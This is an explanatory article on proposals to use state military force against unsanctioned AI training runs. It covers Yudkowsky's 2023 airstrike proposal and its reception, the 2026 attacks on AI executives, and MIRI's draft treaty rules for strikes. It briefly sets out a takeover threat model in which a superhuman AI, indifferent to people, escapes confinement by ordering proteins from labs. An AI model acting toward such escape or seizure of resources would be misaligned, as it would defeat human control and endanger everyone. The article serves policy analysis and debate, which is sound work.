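# Calls to use military force against unsanctioned AI training

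## What is unsanctioned AI training, and what would it mean to stop it by force?

AI training is the computation that produces an AI model. Training is unsanctioned when it breaks a limit set by a treaty, a coalition of states, or a single rival that has declared a red line, which is a limit with a stated response for crossing it. The trainer need not have accepted the limit. A treaty does not normally bind a state that never joined it, but the treaty's members could still regard that state's training as unsanctioned. No treaty restricts AI training today, so the term is hypothetical for now.

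Since 2023, some writers and analysts have argued that governments should be ready to use force to uphold such limits, up to bombing data centers. Their proposals differ considerably in who would do the bombing and why, but public discussion tends to conflate them. All of them depend on the fact that the most advanced AI has so far come from a small number of very large data centers.

### How developers train a frontier model

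A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Computer chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares the predictions with the real text, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Developers repeat this with new batches until the model has processed trillions of tokens. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well.

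Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.) For the first phase, engineers estimate compute with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. According to Meta, the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

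No single chip can do this in a useful time. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need some 600 years to train Llama 3.1, so Meta used up to 16,000 at once. When the work is split, the chips have to pool their corrections before the next cycle can begin, and one slow connection leaves the other chips idle. Developers have therefore packed the chips close together and joined them with very fast cables. This is the main reason frontier training has needed large clusters rather than chips scattered around the world.

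### How large the sites are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest one. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Its chips have about as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. The figures for Colossus 2 are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

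The clearest chip count is for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the site at 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, 824 megawatts and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Each B300 does the work of more than three H100s, so the site equals about a million H100s. Training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the hardware's peak speed. Even at that speed, Abilene could in principle do the whole Llama 3.1 training computation in well under a day.

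Developers have used this growth to train bigger models rather than to finish the old runs sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, keeping pace with the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. The pace has since quickened. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

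### Why data centers are a possible point of control

A government that wants to limit AI training can control chips and buildings more easily than research papers, which cross borders freely, or code, which anyone can copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, whose control let states limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are scarce, and Taiwan is central to their production, so a government can restrict who buys them, as the United States already does. Partly as a result, China's sites remain much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia, has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

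Large sites are also hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they can be recognized from above by rows of fans and cooling units, a line of backup generators along the building, and a nearby electrical substation. At least in the United States, builders also need permits, and an air-quality permit for the generators often shows roughly how much power the site will use.

Large computing clusters are also fragile. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that an attacker can take one offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems whose water did further damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary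 Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. The strikes are evidence that a state can hit such buildings with fairly cheap weapons, and that at least one state was willing to. They have little bearing on whether a state would do so over AI training, or whether such an attack would achieve its purpose.

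There are several reasons to doubt that data centers are as good a handle as the uranium comparison suggests.

Satellite images can show a data center's cooling towers but not what its chips are computing. The same chips that train models also run finished ones for customers (inference), and a site can do both at once for different companies. Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a given site or how much of it they use. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a margin of error from 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, but nobody outside them can say by how much.

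A state that destroyed a site to stop one training run would also destroy a lot else. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amazon had spread a million chips for the AI company Anthropic across three American states, and that most of them were doing inference. A strike on one of those locations would mainly have interrupted a commercial service.

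The need for one big site may also be weakening. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers as early as 2023. Reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model produce attempts, and the chips doing that can exchange data less often. Brookings adds that inference and ongoing research appear to take a growing share of spending on computing, although it cites an analysis in which Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear. If capability comes to depend less on a single enormous run, a limit on such runs will cover less of the development that worries its proponents.

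Finally, developers save copies of the weights at intervals during a training run. If an attacker destroys the data center, the developer can use other chips to resume training from a copy stored elsewhere. How long a strike would delay training therefore depends more on how many other large clusters the developer can use than on how badly the first one is damaged.

Most policies that treat compute as a point of control rely on export controls, chip tracking, or inspections, and involve no violence. Force comes up only as a possible response when somebody ignores the rules.

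### The vocabulary of force

A kinetic strike is a physical attack, such as an airstrike or a missile. In a cyberattack, the attacker breaks into computers and corrupts, slows or halts what they do. Sabotage covers both, along with the work of agents on the inside. A cyberattack can be hard to trace and may do damage that the victim can repair or pretend not to have noticed, whereas a missile strike is too obvious to ignore.

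A state makes a preventive strike to stop a danger that may arise later, and a preemptive strike to forestall an assault it believes is imminent. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two examples of preventive thinking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The textbook case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians dispute it.

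A strike on a training run is almost always preventive in this sense, because training is not an assault and any harm the finished model might do would come later, through further decisions by people or by the model itself. Calling the strike preemptive stretches the word, even for someone who believes that completing the run would by itself set off a catastrophe, because the evidence of danger is a forecast about a technology rather than an enemy's visible preparations to attack.

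Deterrence means discouraging an act by a threat. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gain from the act, while deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail. Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers has worked mainly by punishment, since neither side could stop the other's missiles but each could destroy the other's cities. A threat to wreck a training run works mainly by denial, though it also carries some punishment because the target may be a building worth $30 billion.

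A strike, a threat to strike and a policy of being willing to strike are different things. A threat is a message to someone else and may be a bluff, while a policy of willingness is a decision about what one would do if it came to that. A government may announce such a policy, write it into a treaty or keep it secret, though a secret policy deters no one. An advocate of the policy can sincerely hope that no strike ever takes place, much as a supporter of armed police can hope that nobody gets shot, so "wants to bomb data centers" is usually an unfair summary. But an advocate who means the policy seriously has accepted some chance of a strike and its consequences, even though the threat is meant to make a strike unnecessary.

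### Three proposals that people often confuse

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the first proposal in *Time* magazine in 2023. He argued that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt to large training runs. The second proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is Hendrycks and colleagues' name for a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The third drew attention in 2026, when a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centers.

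| Proposal | Who would strike | Whom | For what reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a worldwide ban | States that uphold the ban, jointly or alone | Anyone who trains beyond the limit, whether or not they joined | The training endangers everyone, whoever does it |
| Deterring any bid for dominance | Any power able to reach the project | Any state that tries to gain unilateral dominance through AI | The bid threatens the striker's survival, whether it succeeds or its makers lose control of the AI |
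| Stopping one rival from getting there first | One state, perhaps with allies | One particular rival | The striker wants to reach advanced AI first, or fears coming second |

The same strike on a data center could serve any of these purposes, but they differ in what the attacking state does with its own AI training. States enforcing a ban would have to stop their own large training runs too. Under MAIM, states would keep building AI but avoid doing so in a way that looked like a grab for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to compete in AI, and they dismiss voluntary industry pauses as unable to change the military rivalry. A state trying to beat its rival would keep training as fast as it could while preventing the rival from doing the same.

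This changes what the target is asked to give up. Under a ban, it gives up something that everyone else has also given up. In the third case, it must accept permanent second place behind a country that has just threatened to bomb it. A government might plausibly agree to a ban but go to war over permanent second place, so evidence that one of these threats would work, or would be disastrous, does not automatically apply to the others.

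The proposals also differ in their likely targets. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States. If a strict worldwide limit took effect tomorrow, American companies would be the first to have to shut down, and under MAIM, a nervous rival would have most reason to watch American projects. Only the third proposal, in its American form, would mainly target China.

All three proposals concern action by states, through their armed forces and intelligence services. None calls for private individuals to attack data centers, or for anyone to attack the people who work in them. A private attack could not serve the purpose that force has in these proposals, because an individual cannot offer a developer's government a treaty or promise that its competitors will stop too.

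## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky propose in 2023, and how was it received?

Yudkowsky's call for force in support of a worldwide ban began as a reply to a much milder request. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider covered it, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and has since passed 31,000. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute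 did not want to halt AI research in general or take existing products off the market.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter and explained why in a TIME article on March 29, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to remove it.

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, was already well known in the AI industry and had been warning about advanced AI since the early 2000s. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quoted a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.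 Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried all night over OpenAI's founding. A profile in TIME (2023) reports that in April 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. By 2023 he had given up on finding a technical way to make such systems safe, and he set about persuading people not to build them.

### The premise

Yudkowsky's whole proposal depends on his claim that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He called this the obvious thing that would happen.

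Yudkowsky argues in the article that nobody can tell from a model's weights what the finished system will aim at. Engineers could in principle give an AI some concern for people, but they do not know how, so they will most likely build one without it. Such an AI could harm people without hating them, because it would have its own uses for the world's resources, including human bodies. People could no more stop it from taking those resources than a ten-year-old could beat a top chess program. Confining it to a computer would not help for long, he argues, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them.

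Yudkowsky also argued that engineers usually learn from their failures, but that nobody would be left to learn from a failure with superhuman AI. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level, so he thought that making such an AI safe could well take another thirty.

Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to stop at a six-month pause. A country can protect itself from most dangerous products with its own laws, but in this case a single hold-out anywhere would undo everyone else's restraint. A ban would have to cover the whole world and last for decades, and its supporters would need a way to deal with any government that refused to join. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore included a willingness to use airstrikes.

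The argument is weakest in its opening premises, that an AI would be indifferent to people and would easily defeat them. The article gives a general reader little reason to believe either, beyond some analogies and the statement that many researchers agree, though Yudkowsky had argued for both at length elsewhere. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may well find the proposal deranged, and some of his readers did. But supporting it does not require near-certainty. Other readers put the chance at 5% or 10% and still thought it high enough to treat large training runs as governments treat nuclear programs. The argument also assumes that force would work, and a person can accept the danger entirely and still doubt that bombing a foreign cluster would reduce it.

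### What he asked governments to do

The proposal starts with an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Existing large clusters would also shut down, and governments and their militaries would get no exemption. Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

Governments would also cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and they would lower the cap over the years because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. The article gives no figures, but suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, would have to fall to about 10^22 FLOP within ten years. A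 single H100 chip at peak speed could do that much computation in about eight weeks. A ban that began with giant data centers would eventually have to cover ordinary computer rooms, which are much less conspicuous targets than Colossus 2.

States would immediately sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training) sold. In the passage that made the article famous, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreements was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." They should also declare openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large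 training runs less likely.

This wording is more radical than it may look. The strike would target a country that never signed the agreement and so had broken no promise. Building a cluster would be enough to trigger it, before anyone had trained anything on it.

Yudkowsky also insisted that nobody present the policy as a contest between nations. If the United States went first, it would have to be clear to China that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Quoted without this context, the sentence about airstrikes reads like a plan for one country to bomb another's computers.

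### The clarifications of March 30 and 31

Within two days Yudkowsky was defending the passage on Twitter. He wrote about the word "violence" on March 30 and about nuclear weapons on March 31, and later attached both replies to the article as addenda.

Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. He flatly denied this, saying that the attackers would use conventional weapons and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had written about was that the other side would retaliate. He thought a coalition should destroy a dangerous data center in a non-signatory country even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

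On this reading, Yudkowsky proposed milder means than his critics supposed, but he was at least as committed to stopping the training as they thought. In the article he had written of "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. In the addendum he imagined Britain, the United States and China facing a Russian cluster that they believed might kill everyone. He argued that they would not let it go ahead, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He added that they should tell Russia this well in advance, since wars have started because one side did not know what the other would fight over.

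The addendum also narrowed the target from any GPU cluster that a country outside the agreement was building, as in the article, to a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth". Yudkowsky did not explain how the coalition would tell such a data center from any other cluster. He wrote of destroying it "preemptively", although such a strike would be preventive.

He conceded to his critics that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance would be doing something "extraordinary" if it announced it would strike a non-signatory, though he thought Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor came close to a precedent. He saw no alternative, because he believed the plan could not work if every country had to join voluntarily.

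Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his proposal. "I expect that we all die," he wrote. He therefore agreed with the common objection that the plan was politically impossible. He was describing what he thought survival would require, whether or not anyone was prepared to do it.

### The White House and the press

The article came up at the White House press briefing on March 30, the day after it appeared, but without any mention of airstrikes. According to the White House transcript, Peter Doocy of Fox News began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October.

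Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI, whom he did not name, as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who complimented his delivery. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", a phrase she used in some form five times during the exchange. Soon afterward, she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

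Nobody in the room mentioned data centers, treaties or force, so the transcript does not support those who have cited the laughter as a sign that officials dismissed Yudkowsky's proposal. The press secretary had no prepared answer to a question about extinction, and nothing in the transcript indicates what the Biden administration thought of military action against AI training.

News outlets emphasized different parts of the article. Business Insider led with the worldwide ban. Data Center Dynamics, whose readers run data centers, opened with the compute cap, the tracking of chips and the readiness to blow up rogue data centers, and quoted the enforcement passage without comment. Futurism was more mocking and wrote, in its own words, that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". It left the sentence about multinational agreements out of its quotations and described the strikes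 as a response to countries that violate the rules, although he had meant countries that never accepted them. The writer still conceded at the end that Yudkowsky's view "may be worth a listen". Neither Data Center Dynamics nor Futurism mentioned the nuclear risk.

The harshest coverage was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. It said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop. He rejected that reading on March 31, and his text does not support it. Vice also made an argument that does not depend on that reading, which was that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, the result would be war, whatever kind of bomb it was. The writer added that no nuclear power could persuade another to give up AI, and that today's language models were nothing like the alien minds Yudkowsky feared.

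Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China had both joined the ban and were together confronting someone else. Vice assumed the two would never agree, so any airstrike would be one superpower attacking the other. If Vice was right, Yudkowsky's plan would fail at its first step, the agreement, before any bombing. A government that launched airstrikes anyway would be treating AI as a conflict between nations, which Yudkowsky had warned against.

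### The charge that he had called for violence

The article's critics soon had a shorthand for it. Mike Solana, who edits the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, for example, titled his piece *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, turning Yudkowsky's conditional policy into an order.

People who already worried about AI debated the article more carefully on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. Many there welcomed the article because it stated plainly how much Yudkowsky was asking for. Others feared that talk of airstrikes would alienate the researchers and officials whose help any agreement would need.

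Yudkowsky's defenders and critics also disagreed about whether the article called for violence. His defenders compared the proposal to existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which states back with the possibility of force, and said that nobody accuses supporters of arms control of inciting violence. The critics replied that the comparison failed because governments have very seldom used force over arms treaties, the cases are controversial, and Yudkowsky wanted to use it against countries that had signed nothing. They considered the proposal a call for preventive war. They said that it might be justified, as some wars are, but that its supporters should then say they favored violence and defend it.

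In his addendum of March 30, Yudkowsky wrote that politics rests on force and that he had learned from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein to admit it. He argued that a person who defies a law goes to jail, and guards may shoot him if he tries to escape. Similarly, enforcing a treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to a war. He had mentioned airstrikes in the article so that readers could see the possible consequences and argue that they were too severe. He rejected the word "violence", however, because people ordinarily use it only for unlawful force. Someone who says that he opposes violence does not usually mean that the police should never lay hands on a mugger. Yudkowsky warned that blurring the difference between lawful and unlawful force might even encourage terrorism.

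Yudkowsky's distinction between police officers and muggers fits ordinary usage, at least within one country, but it is less clear that it covers his own proposal. Police officers act under a law that binds the person they arrest, and he had conceded that agreements normally bind only those who sign. Critics could accept the distinction and still ask what law a non-signatory would have broken.

Yudkowsky's article evidently did not stop many people from supporting a ban, despite fears that it would alienate them, though it may not have contributed to that support either. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This asked for much more than the six-month pause requested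 in the institute's 2023 letter, but more than 134,000 people have signed it, about four times as many as signed the letter. The statement does not mention airstrikes, so the signatures are not evidence of support for them.

### The attacks of 2026

Three years after this argument about violence, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco, at about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, and security staff put out the fire, according to The Decoder (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day. He had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li's Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash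 Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. On July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The suspect joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt dangerous frontier AI, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote that midnight was near and that it was "time to actually act". According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. He also joined an online forum run by Stop AI, a smaller group that blockades and protests at AI companies, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him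 banned. The group says it told him yes and he then stopped posting.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. In a written statement reported by Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson condemning violence against people on any side of the debate.

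Several people still blamed the rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that prominent figures such as Yudkowsky never call for violence, but that nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower turns to extreme action when these figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent. NonZero Newsletter reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the ideas of "doomers" had consequences, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky's book with his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it was easy to lump together people who want to destroy technology and people who want a pause or regulation, and that the mere existence of such groups does not make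 them responsible for violence.

The reported evidence suggests that fear of extinction drove the suspect, and Yudkowsky has done more than almost anyone to spread that fear. But the evidence links the suspect to Yudkowsky's warning of extinction, not to the airstrikes proposed in his TIME article. Weiss-Blatt's argument would apply equally to someone who predicted extinction and opposed any use of force.

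Other incidents that year fit the pattern less well or not at all. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councilor who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police named no suspect and gave no motive, and the project itself was unpopular locally. On April 15 a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis and colleagues report that the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. They also report that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name accused the company of theft and allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment.

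The clearest earlier warning came from inside the protest movement. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers reported to police that a cofounder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year, and he was still missing when Goldman wrote in April.

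### Yudkowsky's fuller answer

After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He condemned the attack and wished Altman no "fire in the night". He also complained that opponents had been misquoting him for three years. He pointed out that he never wrote of "bombing datacenters" and that the phrase he did use was clearly about states defending a ban. TIME had given him one day to write the article, but he thought he had worded that part carefully. He had mentioned airstrikes partly because some treaties exist only on paper and he wanted one that states would enforce. He added that the same critics would have called him naive if he had left enforcement out.

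The essay replaces the 2023 distinction between lawful and unlawful force with a more exact one. Yudkowsky argues that good law threatens force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". The force comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn, so a person who pays his taxes knows that nobody will shoot him over them. The victim of a firebombing, by contrast, could not have known which rule to follow or whose. Yudkowsky wants the threat of an airstrike to work like tax law. If North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear weapons, stole chips and built a data center that nobody could monitor, the great powers would tell it to shut the site down or lose it to conventional weapons. North Korea could avoid the strike by complying.

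This test distinguishes a strike from terrorism quite well, but it distinguishes a strike less well from coercion by stronger countries. An ultimatum before an invasion is also predictable, and the weaker side can also avoid the attack by giving in. Yudkowsky grants that predictable force can be terribly unjust. So the test cannot settle whether a coalition has any right to make rules for North Korea, a question his critics had been asking since 2023.

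One commenter agreed with him that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but did not think this separated states from everyone else. The commenter argued that governments can be capricious too, and that Parliament took up arms against Charles I of England because the king was breaking the rules. Others doubted his claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often. They pointed to the American revolutionaries and said researchers probably prefer to publish that result. A commenter who had reviewed the studies was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest does not.

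Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence, which does not depend on those statistics, is that it would not work because everyone in the industry is replaceable. He argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, Google would appoint someone else, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. He thinks closing down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

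One commenter thought the argument missed how an attacker might reason, which is that Altman is speeding up the race, so removing him would buy time. But the argument does answer this, since Yudkowsky says the time gained would be trivial and the public would turn against the cause.

The same argument applies to governments. If a state bombed one data center today, all the others would keep running, and competitors would take over the owner's customers and chip orders. The airstrike Yudkowsky proposed makes sense only as a way to protect a ban that already holds almost everywhere else, which is how he describes it. A government that bombed a data center without such a ban would have no more reason to expect to stop AI than the man with the Molotov cocktail had.

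## How would a treaty against superintelligence provide for the use of force?

Yudkowsky's 2023 article described the ban he wanted in a few sentences and did not explain who would run it or who would order a strike. He and Soares went somewhat further in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggesting that anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 should have to accept international monitoring. They also repeated that governments must be ready to bomb an unregistered data center even at the risk of nuclear war, arguing that data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

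The book's online supplement, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets out the legal mechanisms. Members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI what legislation would help, and MIRI offered the draft as its answer for a world whose leaders took the danger seriously. It proposes an international agency under a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, that would decide most matters by majority vote. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

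In November 2025, four researchers on MIRI's technical governance team published a revised draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It replaces the 15-member council with a council of the United States and China, which must both agree before the council can act. The researchers chose these two countries because they lead in AI and no limit would hold without them. Other countries could join the agreement, and perhaps later the council. The clause on force is almost unchanged, but the new council changes how it would work in practice.

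Governments are not expected to sign such a treaty soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how they might reach one in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and agreeing to binding limits on training only after several smaller steps.

### Which training the draft bans

The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to one.

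A developer would need permission for a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of experts, show them its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before training began. The supplement's rule was looser, since a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and the technical body could license larger ones for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

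Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, and they call their compute thresholds guesses. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, so a legal training run could become a violation from one day to the next. The change would last 30 days unless the council approved it for longer.

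### Chips, inspectors and researchers

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. They would give the technical body a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

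The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so anyone with an undeclared cluster of that size would need a long time to break the ban. One reader objected that such a cluster would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest current training runs, and proposed allowing 64 chips. The team replied that the disagreement came mostly from its own much lower ceiling on training.

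Finding the clusters is harder than defining them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit is well below the size they are confident anyone could find without help from the host government.

Inspectors at declared sites would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They might also require slow cables between chips, because chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one. The technical body could call for mechanisms that let the council switch chips off remotely. If nobody could verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

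MIRI acknowledges in the supplement that gathering chips together also makes them easier to strike. It gives the example of Iran, which agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working uranium centrifuges at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States attacked both in June 2025. A government that read this might well be reluctant to give anyone a register of its clusters. In the corresponding passage of the November draft, Scher and colleagues leave out Iran and say only that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, which strengthens deterrence by denial.

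Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Yudkowsky had proposed to keep lowering the cap in response, but the draft also tries to slow the improvement itself by restricting research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to forbid. Members could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work in the field, track their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible.

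### From a suspicion to a strike

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of hiding a cluster has several steps to take before it uses force, and different people make the decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the suspected member for an explanation | Any member | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Inspect the suspected site at short notice | Any member may ask; the United States and China must both agree | 24 hours to let inspectors in |
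| Find a violation, then order more monitoring, demand the chips, call for sanctions or recommend force | The United States and China together | None |
| Impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council | Each member for itself | None |
| Sabotage, seize or bomb the chips | Any member for itself | The council reviews the action afterward |

Oddly, an inspection requires the consent of both the United States and China, but any member may launch an attack alone. The articles on inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to recuse itself, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the supplement, a majority of the 15 council members could have overruled them. If the United States could not get an inspection, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and it could then act on their reports without asking the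 council.

Article XII sets conditions for the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions". Force requires credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. It must be necessary and proportionate, and the article describes it as a last resort. The attacker may not annex territory, change the government or take resources, and should limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression if it meets these conditions.

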